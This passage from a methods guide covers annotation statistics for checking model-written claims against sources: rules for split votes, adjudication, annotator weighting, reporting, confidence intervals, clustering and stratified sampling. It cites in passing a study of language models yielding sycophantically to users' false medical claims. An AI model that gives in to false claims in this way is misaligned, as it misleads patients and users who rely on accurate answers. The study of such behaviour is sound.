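The experts were two of the paper's authors, who didn't see the original labels or the models' answers. At first they agreed on 75.7% of the texts they reread, with a kappa of 0.486. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 93.2%, with a kappa of 0.851. The higher kappa shows that they settled most of their disputes, but not whether they settled them correctly. One expert may have persuaded the other, and after a discussion their labels are no longer independent evidence.

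A panel can estimate its annotators' false-alarm rate by testing them on known-answer items that are clearly supported, and their rate of missed errors by testing them on items that are clearly unsupported. It needs a fair number of both. If an annotator rejects five of 100 supported items, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Such an annotator could reject 6% of the labels in a collection with no errors.

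## What to do with split decisions

The team needs one figure for the share of claims supported by their sources. The 258 unanimous pairs in the example table are easy to count, but there are several reasonable ways to count the 42 split decisions, and they give supported rates from 80% to 94%.

| Rule | What it assumes about a split | Supported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The lone annotator made a mistake | 267 of 300 | 89.0% |
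| Unanimity required, so any dissent counts against the claim | Whoever rejected the claim saw a real gap | 240 of 300 | 80.0% |
| One vote is enough | Whoever accepted the claim found real support | 282 of 300 | 94.0% |
| Discussion, or a further annotator | A closer look would settle it | 240 to 282 of 300 | 80.0% to 94.0% |
| Splits dropped | The remaining pairs are typical of all 300 | 240 of 258 | 93.0% |
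| Separate "unclear" label | The pair has no single correct label | 240 of 300, with 42 unclear | 80.0%, with 14.0% unclear |
| Mean vote share | Readers really do differ | 789 of 900 votes | 87.7% |

A difference of 14 points is 70,000 claims across the collection of 500,000 pairs. It is larger than the uncertainty from drawing only 300 pairs, which is about 3.5 points either side of the majority figure. The team can't tell from the votes what caused a split, so it can't tell which assumption is right. If it chooses its rule before anyone sees the votes, it at least can't pick a rule because it gives the best result.

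### Counting the votes

Split decisions are usually settled by majority vote. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of how researchers check their datasets, describes majority voting as a strong baseline that assumes all annotators are equally reliable and make mistakes at random. Three annotators choosing between two labels always produce a majority, but with three labels they can all disagree. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, three annotators chose three different labels for 152 of 3,600 items, and a senior researcher had to decide.

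*The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises majority voting for treating disagreement as noise and silencing minority views, particularly on subjective questions such as whether a remark is toxic. This objection is weaker for entailment, where annotators compare two texts under written instructions. But a lone dissenter sometimes knows something the others don't. A linguist who recognises the phonetic symbol ɲ as the Spanish ñ would be outvoted by two colleagues who have never seen it, and the team would not learn why the linguist disagreed.

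A stricter team can require all three annotators to accept a claim. With the sensitivity and specificity estimated earlier for the example panel (96.9% and 79.1%), this rule accepts almost no unsupported claims, but about 24 of the 60 pairs it rejects are actually supported. That may be a good trade-off for clinical notes, especially if someone will recheck the rejected claims. The rule's 80% acceptance rate therefore underestimates the share of claims that are supported.

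The phrase "we required unanimity" is also ambiguous. Some teams mean that they label a pair "unsupported" unless all three annotators vote "supported", which gives 80.0%. Others mean that they leave a pair unlabelled unless all three agree, which gives 93.0% if they then drop the unlabelled pairs.

Under the most lenient rule, a claim fails only if no annotator accepts it, so the 18 pairs that fail are a useful list of clear failures. Both extreme rules depend heavily on panel size, because each extra annotator is another chance for someone to disagree. With seven annotators of the same skill, the strict rule would pass about 71% of the same claims and the lenient rule about 98%.

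### Discussion

Discussion works well when one annotator missed a sentence that another can point to. It works less well when the annotators read the same sentence differently, because the more confident or senior person may prevail, and the final label won't show that this happened.

*EVENT5Ws* (2026), a dataset of events described in documents, has a written procedure for split decisions. When two of three annotators agree, the third sees their answers and is asked to reconsider. If they still disagree, an expert decides. A dissenter who sees two matching answers is under some pressure to switch, and the TREC assessors described earlier agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its label. If every dissenter in the example table switched to the majority answer, the supported rate would be 89.0%, the same as by majority vote, but the panel would appear unanimous on all 300 pairs.

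It is safer for the dissenter to quote the passage they based their label on before seeing the other votes. The others can then check the passage, and if it settles the disagreement, the team has a record of why the label changed.

### A further annotator

It seems natural to let a fourth person settle a 2–1 vote, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose again that each annotator is independently right about a clear pair with probability a. The probability that exactly two of three are right is 3a²(1 − a), and the probability that only one is right is 3a(1 − a)². So when the panel splits, the majority is right with probability

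3a²(1 − a) / [3a²(1 − a) + 3a(1 − a)²] = a

A new annotator with the same skill is also right with probability a, so letting that person overrule the panel gains nothing on average. Adding two new votes to the existing three and taking the majority of five does help. If annotators are 95% accurate, this raises accuracy on the split pairs from 95% to 99.3% and requires 84 extra labels in the example table. A single adjudicator is useful only if they are better than the panel, through expertise, more time or access to more evidence.

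Medical teams often have a senior colleague settle split decisions. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements between two annotators who had answered questions about patients' records. The study also separated disagreements that would change a clinical decision from those that wouldn't. An entailment panel could usefully do the same, since a dispute over rounding matters less than one over whether a patient has a disease.

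A third annotator can also save money if the team starts with only two. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check labels for a study of how well software recognises unoriginal research ideas. Each of 100 rows paired a research paper with an earlier paper and a peer reviewer's comment. The annotators decided whether the reviewer was really disputing the newer paper's originality, and whether the earlier paper was the work the reviewer had in mind. The task closely resembles entailment labelling, because annotators judged what a passage supports and were told not to search the literature themselves, but it differs in that they were interpreting a reviewer's intention.

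| Question | Rows on which the first two agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reviewer really disputing originality? | 81 | 0.62 |
| Is this the right earlier paper? | 73 | 0.47 |
| What type of dispute is it? | 52 | 0.40 |

A third annotator re-marked the 63 rows where the first two disagreed on at least one of the three questions, in shuffled order and without seeing their answers. By majority vote, 59 of the 100 disputes were genuine and 67 had the right earlier paper. The researchers dropped the question about the type of dispute because agreement on it was so low.

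The first two annotators split on the main question in only 19 of the 63 rows, so the total makes that question look more contentious than it was. They split on the second question in 27. At least 17 of the 63 rows therefore went to the third annotator only because of the question the researchers later dropped. The blinding was good but incomplete, because the third annotator learned from the instructions that the others disagreed on these rows. Someone who knows that every item is contentious may look harder for problems. Mixing in some rows on which the first two agreed would have prevented this.

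In the example table, a team that consulted the third annotator only when the first two disagreed would get the same majority labels for all 300 pairs. If the three annotators dissented equally often, the team would need about 628 labels instead of 900. But it would miss about 14 of the 42 splits, the ones where the third annotator would have dissented.

The amount of adjudication also depends on whether disputes are sent on as single steps or whole responses. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), annotators judged each step of models' reasoning, and raw agreement on the yes-or-no questions was at least 95.0%. Yet 823 of 2,598 responses (31.7%) went to a further annotator, because a single disputed step sent the whole response. A team that splits long answers into many claims but adjudicates whole answers can expect to send many of them to adjudication, even when agreement on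 individual claims is high.

### Why dropping splits flatters a dataset

Dropping the 42 split decisions raises the supported rate in the example table from 89.0% to 93.0%, because it removes 15 of the 33 pairs that the majority rejected (45%) but only 27 of the 267 that the majority accepted (10%). Assuming the unanimous labels are all correct, 93.0% would be the right figure for the full sample only if 39 of the 42 split pairs were supported, but the majority accepted only 27 of them.

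Dropping splits lowers the acceptance rate when annotators reject most of the claims. If the counts in the table were reversed, with 240 unanimous rejections and 18 unanimous acceptances, the majority rate would be 11% and dropping splits would lower it to 7%. Most teams that audit model-written claims have collections in which annotators accept most claims, so dropping splits nearly always makes their results look better.

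Dropping split pairs also raises the measured agreement to 100%, and kappa to 1, because every remaining pair is unanimous. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), which concerns the position a text takes on a topic, excludes items whose ambiguity the annotators couldn't resolve, and lists as one benefit that this "prevents difficult cases from artificially lowering" agreement. But the lower figure isn't artificial, because the difficult cases are part of the data and anyone using the full collection will still encounter them. In a collection like the example, about 70,000 pairs would split a panel.

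When researchers use the labels to test an automatic judge, dropping split items removes the cases the judge is most likely to get wrong. It can also change which judge looks best, as the cleaned benchmarks of Seo and colleagues suggest. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested language models that extract details about annotation from research papers. They started with 61 papers and kept 41, excluding a paper if annotators couldn't agree on how many annotation tasks it contained even after a third opinion, or if at least two judged that it had more than three difficult tasks. The best model did about as well as the human annotators on the remaining papers, which people had found manageable. Its accuracy could be lower on the 1,603 papers it later processed.

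It makes sense to exclude pairs that don't belong in the collection, such as those with a claim cut off halfway or a source that failed to load. The team can identify these pairs before the vote and should report how many there were.

### Leaving splits unsettled and testing whether they matter

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) didn't adjudicate their split decisions. They had written a program that checks whether a number in a paper by an AI agent comes from the experiment it is supposed to describe. Two annotators each gave 48 numbers one of four labels and disagreed on three. The main results use the first annotator's labels, which covered a slightly larger sample. In that sample, 27 of the 29 numbers that the program had certified (93%) were traceable to the right experiment. Among numbers on which both annotators agreed, the figure was 94%.

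Comparing results with and without the splits takes little work and is much better than dropping them without saying so. It is a mild test, though, because it only removes difficult cases. A stricter test would count every disputed number against the program. Even that would have changed little here, because the annotators disagreed in only one of the 48 cases about whether a number was traceable at all.

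Three disagreements remained after the first annotator revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules, following a consistency review that involved an AI assistant. The second annotator had independently chosen the revised label each time, so the revisions raised kappa from 0.75 to 0.89. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report both figures. Correcting the labels was sensible, but 0.75 better indicates how consistently two people apply the rules on their own.

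### A separate label for unclear pairs

A third label avoids forcing a verdict on cases like the converted trawler. The team can assign it after a split vote, as in the table of rules, or offer it to annotators as a choice. Offering it as a choice adds another boundary that annotators have to agree on.

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) offered two such labels to the 11 annotators who checked 660 model-written summaries. "Questionable" was for passages that some people would consider unsupported and others wouldn't. "Benign" was for passages that clearly went beyond the source but that a reader would accept because common knowledge or logic backed them. The other two labels were "consistent" and "unwanted". Each summary took the worst label an annotator had given to any part of it.

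Alpha was 0.748 for the two clear labels. It was 0.679 when the researchers merged "benign" with "consistent" and compared the result with "unwanted", and 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third category. They concede that agreement on both intermediate labels was low, and take this as evidence that borderline cases are subjective and need their own labels. That is reasonable, but when annotators can't agree on which cases are borderline, their labels don't give a reliable count of them.

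Interpreting the alphas also requires knowing the procedure. Annotators first worked alone, with alpha as low as 0, and then discussed their disagreements. They were encouraged to keep their judgments if they were confident, which should have reduced the pressure to conform, but much of the final agreement still came from the discussion.

The intermediate labels greatly affected the results. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that failed under three ways of grouping the labels, and each model's rank among the ten tested. The researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary summaries.

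| Model | "Unwanted" only | Plus "questionable" | Plus "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (joint 7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet often added information that was acceptable but absent from the source. It ranks fourth if a reader accepts such additions and seventh if not. The "benign" label is more about harm than doubt, and under the AIS instruction to accept only what follows from the source, every "benign" passage would be unsupported. A team that wants to record both would do better to ask annotators about each separately.

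*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) recorded annotators' uncertainty separately from their labels. Five annotators, four freelancers and one author of the paper, labeled 560 claims from AI-written answers to questions about the news and could also mark that they were uncertain. The label for conflicting evidence with no clear resolution made up only 1.6% of all labels, but at least one annotator reported uncertainty on 44% of the claims. People seem much more willing to report doubt about a label than to label the evidence as unresolved.

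Alpha was 0.49 for the whole set, 0.68 for claims on which nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 for the rest. Some of this gap could come from different mixes of labels in the two groups, since alpha depends on prevalence. The uncertainty marks still seem to be an easy way to find pairs that need a second look. They will miss some, because an alpha of 0.68 means that annotators disagreed a good deal even when all of them were confident. Riedler and colleagues found the same with photo captions.

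The final label was the majority's for 81% of claims and the author's for the rest. The author decided the label when a claim needed evidence from articles that the freelancers hadn't seen, when there was no majority, or when the researchers concluded that the annotators had misapplied the instructions or missed evidence. The first reason accounted for about 13% of claims and the other two for roughly 6%. Overruling a majority that missed a relevant passage is defensible, but here the person with the final say was also an author of the method that the labels would test. An outside adjudicator who hadn't seen the method's output would have been a better choice.

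### Keeping the vote shares

The team can leave a split unsettled and record the share of the panel that accepted the claim, such as two thirds. The average share over the example table is 87.7%, which is also the rate a randomly chosen panel member would report on average. It is slightly below the majority rate because each of the 27 split pairs with a supported majority loses a third of a point, while each of the 15 with an unsupported majority gains a third. Unlike the rates under the two extreme rules, the average share doesn't tend to rise or fall as the panel grows.

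Vote shares are much less informative about a single pair. Three votes can produce only four different shares. If two of three annotators accept a claim, the 95% interval for the share of all such annotators who would accept it runs from 9% to 99%. In ChaosNLI, describing individual pairs well took 100 votes per pair.

A vote also doesn't show which other labels the annotator would have accepted. Two people may label the fishing-boat claim supported, one because the other label seems wrong and the other because they couldn't decide and picked at random. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that forcing a single choice loses information even if nobody makes mistakes. The remedy is to let annotators select every label they consider defensible. The paper also distinguishes "hard" aggregation, which gives each item one label, from "soft" aggregation, which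 keeps the probability of each label. Researchers rarely use soft aggregation when they test automatic judges. With hard labels, a judge is penalized equally for rejecting a claim accepted 2–1 and one accepted 3–0.

### Sending people only the disputed claims

Many teams now have two models label everything and ask a person to decide only where the models differ. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled the claims twice, once from the authors' replies to the review and once from the paper under review, using four labels that ranged from supported to not determined.

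| Evidence | Models agreed | Sent to a person | Neither model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' replies | 480 | 320 | 26 |
| The paper itself | 459 | 341 | 35 |

The person saw both labels in random order, without the models' names, and could choose one or supply another. Both models were wrong in 8% to 10% of the disagreements. The person caught these errors only because the two wrong labels differed. If both models had given the same wrong label, the claim would have been among the 480 or 459 that nobody checked at this stage.

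Suppose two models label 1,000 claims as supported or unsupported, and each is wrong on 100. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on about 10 claims and disagree on about 180. A person who settles all the disagreements correctly leaves 10 errors. If half of each model's mistakes are shared, they are both wrong on 50 claims and disagree on 100. The second pair looks better because it agrees more often and leaves the person fewer claims to settle, but five times as many errors remain.

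In a separate check by Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, two people labelled 300 of the claims by hand, and the final automated labels matched their consensus on 271 (90.3%). The models had agreed on 60% of claims in the full set based on authors' replies. If they agreed at the same rate on these 300 and the arbitrator settled every dispute correctly, all 29 mismatches would be among the roughly 180 claims on which the models agreed, an error rate of 16%. The true rate for those claims is probably lower, since the arbitrator must have made some mistakes too. The researchers acknowledge that the check can't rule out a bias that the models share with the annotators' guidelines.

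They also released a subset of 175 claims that received the same label in both versions of the task. This filter is stronger than agreement between the models alone, because the evidence differed between versions, but both labels came from the same two models.

Human panels also miss errors in unanimous labels when an adjudicator sees only split decisions. The team can address this by mixing a random sample of unanimous pairs in with the splits, without marking which is which. In the example table, adding 60 of the 258 unanimous pairs would bring the adjudicator's load to 102 pairs. The team could then make a first estimate of how many unanimous labels are wrong, and the adjudicator could no longer assume that the annotators had disagreed on every pair.

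### Weighting annotators by reliability

A careless annotator's vote should count for less. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing any correct labels.

1. Start from the majority labels.
2. Treat these as correct and estimate the share of supported claims and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use the estimates to calculate the probability that each pair is supported, given who voted for what.
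4. Repeat the second step with these probabilities in place of the labels, and continue until the figures stop changing.

In the third step, the odds that a pair is supported start at p/(1 − p), where p is the share of supported claims. Each "supported" vote multiplies the odds by that annotator's sensitivity/(1 − specificity), and each "unsupported" vote multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. If we use the figures that fit the example table and treat all three annotators as identical, a pair with a 2–1 supported vote has an 86% probability of being supported, and a pair with a 2–1 unsupported vote has a 5% probability. The resulting labels match the majority vote, but the label from a 2–1 supported vote is less certain than the label from a 2–1 unsupported vote.

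The method can do more when the data show who cast each vote, but a panel of three gives it very little data. The shares of the eight possible vote patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven are free to vary. The model has seven unknowns, two for each annotator and one for the share of supported claims. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, describe doctors' use of the same model to assess medical tests when no perfect test exists. By their formula, three tests leave no spare data to check whether the model fits. Two annotators give only three free shares for five unknowns, a problem that *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* works through for two malaria tests. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* therefore gives three as the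 minimum for a single population.

The number of pairs is the other constraint. Only about 36 of the 300 pairs in the example are truly unsupported, and the method has to estimate each annotator's specificity from those. Even if those 36 were known, the 95% interval for a specificity of 79% would run from about 63% to 89%. With everything else unchanged, a claim accepted in a 2–1 vote has a 66% probability of being supported if both accepting annotators have a specificity of 63%, and a 96% probability if both have a specificity of 89%. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the general method often overfits small datasets. A third label would make this worse by raising the number of unknowns per annotator from two to six.

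Weighting the votes also improves little when the annotators are good. Leaving aside how common supported claims are, an annotator must be more than 98.8% accurate to outweigh two colleagues who are each 90% accurate. On the example panel, the majority is already right on about 98.4% of pairs if mistakes are independent, so even perfect weighting could correct at most 1.6% of the labels.

Simulations that favour the method tend to use much worse annotators. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated annotators, some deliberately adversarial, cast three, five or seven votes per item. The full Dawid–Skene method was six to seven points more accurate than majority voting, and about three points more accurate without the adversaries. A simpler scheme with one weight per annotator made no difference with three votes. The majority of three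 was wrong on a fifth of the items, which left far more errors to correct than a trained panel would. The method is well worth using with a large crowd of anonymous workers.

Weighting annotators by how often they agree with their peers can also favor the wrong people. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this approach "a popularity contest for labels". *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example with two types of item, where some workers are expert in only one type. The method gives those workers the most weight on every item and so mislabels the other type, while majority voting remains accurate. A panel with two clinicians and a statistician could have this problem if some claims are about diagnoses and others about confidence intervals.

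Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated about half a million datasets in which two of four medical tests tended to miss the same patients, and analysed them as if all mistakes were independent. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests, by a median of nine percentage points, and underestimated the specificity of the other two. The standard diagnostic plots identified the related pair in only 12% of cases and wrongly indicated the other two tests in 65%. Two annotators who trained together and share a misreading could likewise look more reliable than they are, and make the one person who reads the instructions correctly look less reliable. Known-answer items are a better basis for weights on a small panel, because they don't depend on what the other annotators think.

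### Reporting splits so that readers can recount them

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors usually reported who the annotators were and how many items they labelled, but often left out how they settled disagreements. Papers that used annotation to evaluate a model's output reported less than papers that built a dataset, even though the main claim often depended on the evaluation.

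A single missing number can prevent readers from calculating the exact result under a different rule for split decisions. In the study of disputed originality, readers can work out from the published agreement, kappa and final count only that the first two annotators both considered the dispute genuine in between 40 and 51 of the 100 rows. Requiring both votes would therefore replace the published 59 with a figure in that range, while accepting either vote would give a figure between 59 and 70. Publishing the number of rows on which both said yes would make both figures exact.

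When annotators choose between two labels, readers need only the number of votes for each label before any discussion to apply every counting rule in this section. To weight annotators, they also need to know how each person voted on each pair, with people identified by code names if necessary. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends publishing these raw labels alongside the final ones.

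If people settled the splits, readers also need the final label for each one, who decided it, and whether that person could see the earlier votes. Excluded pairs should stay in the file with their votes and the reason for exclusion, so that readers can recompute the rates with them included. If the team checked any unanimous pairs, it should report how many and what it found. A team that can't release its votes can still report the majority rate alongside the strictest and most lenient rates.

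## What a few hundred pairs show about a large dataset

Once the team has chosen a rule for split decisions, it has one supported rate for its sample. In the constructed example table, a majority of annotators accepted 267 of 300 pairs, or 89.0%. The team wants the rate for all 500,000 pairs but has read only 0.06% of them.

### Why the size of the collection hardly matters

A sample that small sounds inadequate, but its precision depends almost entirely on how many pairs the team draws, not on how many it leaves behind. If 11% of the claims in a collection are unsupported, each random draw has an 11% chance of picking one, whether there are 5,000 pairs or 500,000. The collection's size matters only when the sample uses up a noticeable part of it. Statisticians then multiply the margin of error by the finite-population correction,

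√((N − n) / (N − 1))

where N is the number of pairs in the collection and n the number in the sample.

| Pairs in the collection | Correction | Margin of error for 300 pairs at 89% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84 | ±3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | ±3.4 points |
| 50,000 | 0.997 | ±3.5 points |
| 500,000 | 0.9997 | ±3.5 points |

All of this assumes that every pair was equally likely to be selected. The first 300 rows of a file might come from one website or one week, and no formula can correct for that afterwards.

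### An interval for the supported rate

The textbook interval for a proportion is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate in the sample. It works badly when p is close to 0 or 1, and if all 300 claims were supported it would run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.89 and n = 300, the first two terms in the brackets add up to 0.8964, the part after ± is 0.0360 and the divisor is 1.0128. The interval therefore runs from 0.8604/1.0128 to 0.9324/1.0128, or 85.0% to 92.1%. In the full collection, that is about 425,000 to 460,000 supported claims.

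If the team drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The "true rate" here is the share of claims that this panel's majority would accept if it labelled the whole dataset, because the interval does not account for annotator error.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook interval on simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, prefer "exact" intervals, which contain the true value at least as often as stated but are slightly wider. For the example table, an exact interval runs from 84.9% to 92.3%, so the choice of interval matters little at this size. Reporting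 no interval is a bigger problem, and a common one in model evaluation according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for calculating intervals.

The table gives Wilson intervals for other rates and sample sizes, with the width in points.

| Rate in the sample | 100 pairs | 300 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.4–59.6% (19.2) | 44.4–55.6% (11.2) | 46.9–53.1% (6.2) |
| 80% | 71.1–86.7% (15.5) | 75.1–84.1% (9.0) | 77.4–82.4% (5.0) |
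| 90% | 82.6–94.5% (11.9) | 86.1–92.9% (6.8) | 88.0–91.7% (3.7) |
| 95% | 88.8–97.8% (9.0) | 91.9–96.9% (5.0) | 93.5–96.2% (2.7) |
| 99% | 94.6–99.8% (5.3) | 97.1–99.7% (2.6) | 98.2–99.5% (1.3) |

Confidence intervals are narrower when the support rate is high, but they can still leave the failure rate uncertain. If 95 of 100 sampled pairs are supported, the result is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, a fivefold range. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many pairs.

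Annotating more pairs also wouldn't narrow the 14-point gap between the strictest and most lenient rules for split votes, which is twice as wide as the 7-point interval for the example table. If the team requires unanimity, its interval is 75.1% to 84.1%. If one vote is enough, the interval is 90.7% to 96.2%, which doesn't overlap with the first. With 1,200 pairs in the same proportions, each interval would be about half as wide, but the rates would still be 14 points apart. In this example, the team would do better to spend the next week working on the instructions than annotating another 900 pairs.

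A team that only has to decide whether a dataset is good enough can sometimes check fewer items. Klie and colleagues borrow a method from manufacturing called acceptance sampling. In its sequential form, an inspector checks items one at a time and stops once the evidence is clear enough to accept or reject the batch. They tried it on CoNLL 2003, a dataset of news text with names marked, where 6.4% of sentences contained an error. The inspector needed fewer than 100 sentences on average under a plan meant to accept an error rate of 2% and reject one of 5%, compared with 278 under a plan with a fixed sample size. The saving shrinks when the true error rate falls between the two limits. On a set of film reviews with 2.0% wrong labels and limits of 1% and 3%, the best sequential plan needed about 460 reviews on average, and the verdicts were inconclusive. The method also doesn't estimate the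 error rate, which most audits have to report.

### Rare faults and small groups

Suppose the panel finds no errors in 300 pairs. If the true error rate is e, the probability of that result is (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 1%. The team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For n pairs with no errors, the bound is approximately 3/n. In a collection of 500,000 pairs, a rate just under 1% means almost 5,000 errors. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs with no errors.

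By the same arithmetic, a sample can easily miss an uncommon fault altogether, such as a model reversing the two arms of a clinical trial.

| Frequency of the fault | Pairs affected in 500,000 | Chance that 300 pairs include none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 97% |

A team that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a 1-in-1,000 fault needs about 3,000 random pairs. If the team already suspects a particular fault, searching the full dataset for it takes far less work. For example, a program can check every pair for empty sources or for numbers that appear in the claim but not in the source.

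Rates for parts of the collection are much less precise than the overall rate. If 30 of the 300 pairs come from clinical notes and 27 of those are supported, the rate is 90% and the interval runs from 74% to 97%. The team would need about 300 pairs from clinical notes alone to estimate that rate as precisely as the overall rate.

Comparing many small groups can also suggest differences that don't exist. Suppose the sample contains 30 claims from each of ten source types, and the true rate of supported claims is 89% for every type. There is still a 67% chance that at least one type will show a rate of 80% or lower in the sample. Someone might then spend time explaining why that type is worse.

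### Pairs that share a question or a source

The intervals so far assume that each pair is an independent draw. Often the pairs aren't independent, because a team labels several claims from each answer. If the model misunderstood a question, several claims from that answer may fail together, and a fourth failure adds little information to the first three.

The usual measure of this overlap is the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if claims from the same question are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always get the same label. With m claims per question, clustering multiplies the variance of the rate by the design effect,

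1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of pairs by it gives the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative. Take 284 pairs from 72 questions, the size of the expert check in SourceCheckup, an automated system for checking medical citations. There are 3.94 pairs per question. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2.94 × 0.3, or 1.88, and the sample is worth about 151 independent pairs. If 89% of the claims were supported, the interval would widen from 84.8–92.1% to about 83.0–93.1%.

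The result depends on the assumed value of 0.3. At 0.1, the sample would be equivalent to 219 independent pairs, and at 1 it would be equivalent to 72, one for each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, provides some measured values. He calculated standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks, first treating every question as independent and then allowing for groups of related questions. The questions in a group are about the same passage in DROP and RACE-H, and are translations of the same problem in MGSM. The last two columns come from applying the design-effect formula to his figures.

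| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Implied ρ | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 0.09 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 0.28 | 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is about a third as large. The correlations behind this difference are between a model's scores, not between support labels, but they suggest that 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the correlation between labels rather than a pessimistic one.

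Even a low correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per group and ρ at 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to users' false medical claims, two people labelled 480 items, 48 for each medical question. At the same correlation, those items would provide about as much information as 84 independent ones. The researchers allowed for a design effect when they chose the sample size, which few teams do.

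Clustering can also have little effect on standard errors. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. Users rarely submitted the same prompt twice, and adjusting for shared prompts barely changed the standard errors. Clustering would usually matter just as little in a random sample of 300 single claims from 500,000, unless a few sources account for much of the collection.

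Once a team has labels, it can estimate the overlap from the data instead of guessing ρ. Miller's clustered standard error does this by adding up, within each group, the products of every two items' deviations from the average. If failures tend to occur together, those products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. Bowyer and colleagues found that this method also gives intervals that are too narrow when the dataset is small, and they prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group its own rate.

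Labelling several claims per source can still be worthwhile, because the annotator reads the source only once. Suppose each question has one source, which takes four minutes to read, and each claim takes another minute to judge. The 284 pairs would take each annotator about nine and a half hours and give as much information as 151 independent pairs. In the same time, the annotator could judge one claim from each of 114 sources, which would give only 114 independent pairs. With these numbers, the best choice is about three claims per source. Reporting the result as if it came from 284 unrelated pairs would overstate its precision.

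### Balanced samples and difficult samples

If only one claim in nine is unsupported, a random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. Many researchers therefore choose equal numbers from each label, or pick pairs that look difficult. In *Why LLMs Give In*, the automatic judge had called half of the labelled items sycophantic. MedHal's sample was also balanced. The rates in such samples partly reflect how the researchers chose the items, so the share of wrong labels in MedHal's sample need not match the share in the full dataset.

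Stratified sampling keeps the advantage without losing the overall rate. The team divides the collection into groups, called strata, samples each at random and weights each group's result by its share of the collection. Suppose an automatic judge flags 10% of a constructed collection as probably unsupported. The team labels 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs, and finds that 111 of the flagged claims (74%) and 6 of the unflagged ones (4%) are unsupported. In the sample as a whole, 39% of the claims are unsupported, which says nothing useful about the collection. The weighted rate is

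0.10 × 74% + 0.90 × 4% = 11.0%

The team can divide its 300 pairs between the strata in other ways. The table shows what to expect if the rates within the strata are the same.

| Design | Flagged pairs | Unflagged pairs | Unsupported claims found | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 30 | About 270 | 33 | ±3.5 points |
| In proportion to the strata | 30 | 270 | 33 | ±2.6 points |
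| Most precise overall rate | 60 | 240 | 54 | ±2.5 points |
| Equal numbers | 150 | 150 | 117 | ±2.9 points |

Sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged pairs gives a slightly less precise rate than the other stratified designs, but it finds more than three times as many failures for study as a proportional sample, which seems a very good trade. However, the overall rate then depends heavily on the unflagged pairs. Each of them represents 3,000 pairs in a collection of 500,000, so a single annotation error there moves the estimate by 0.6 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 for an error on a flagged pair.

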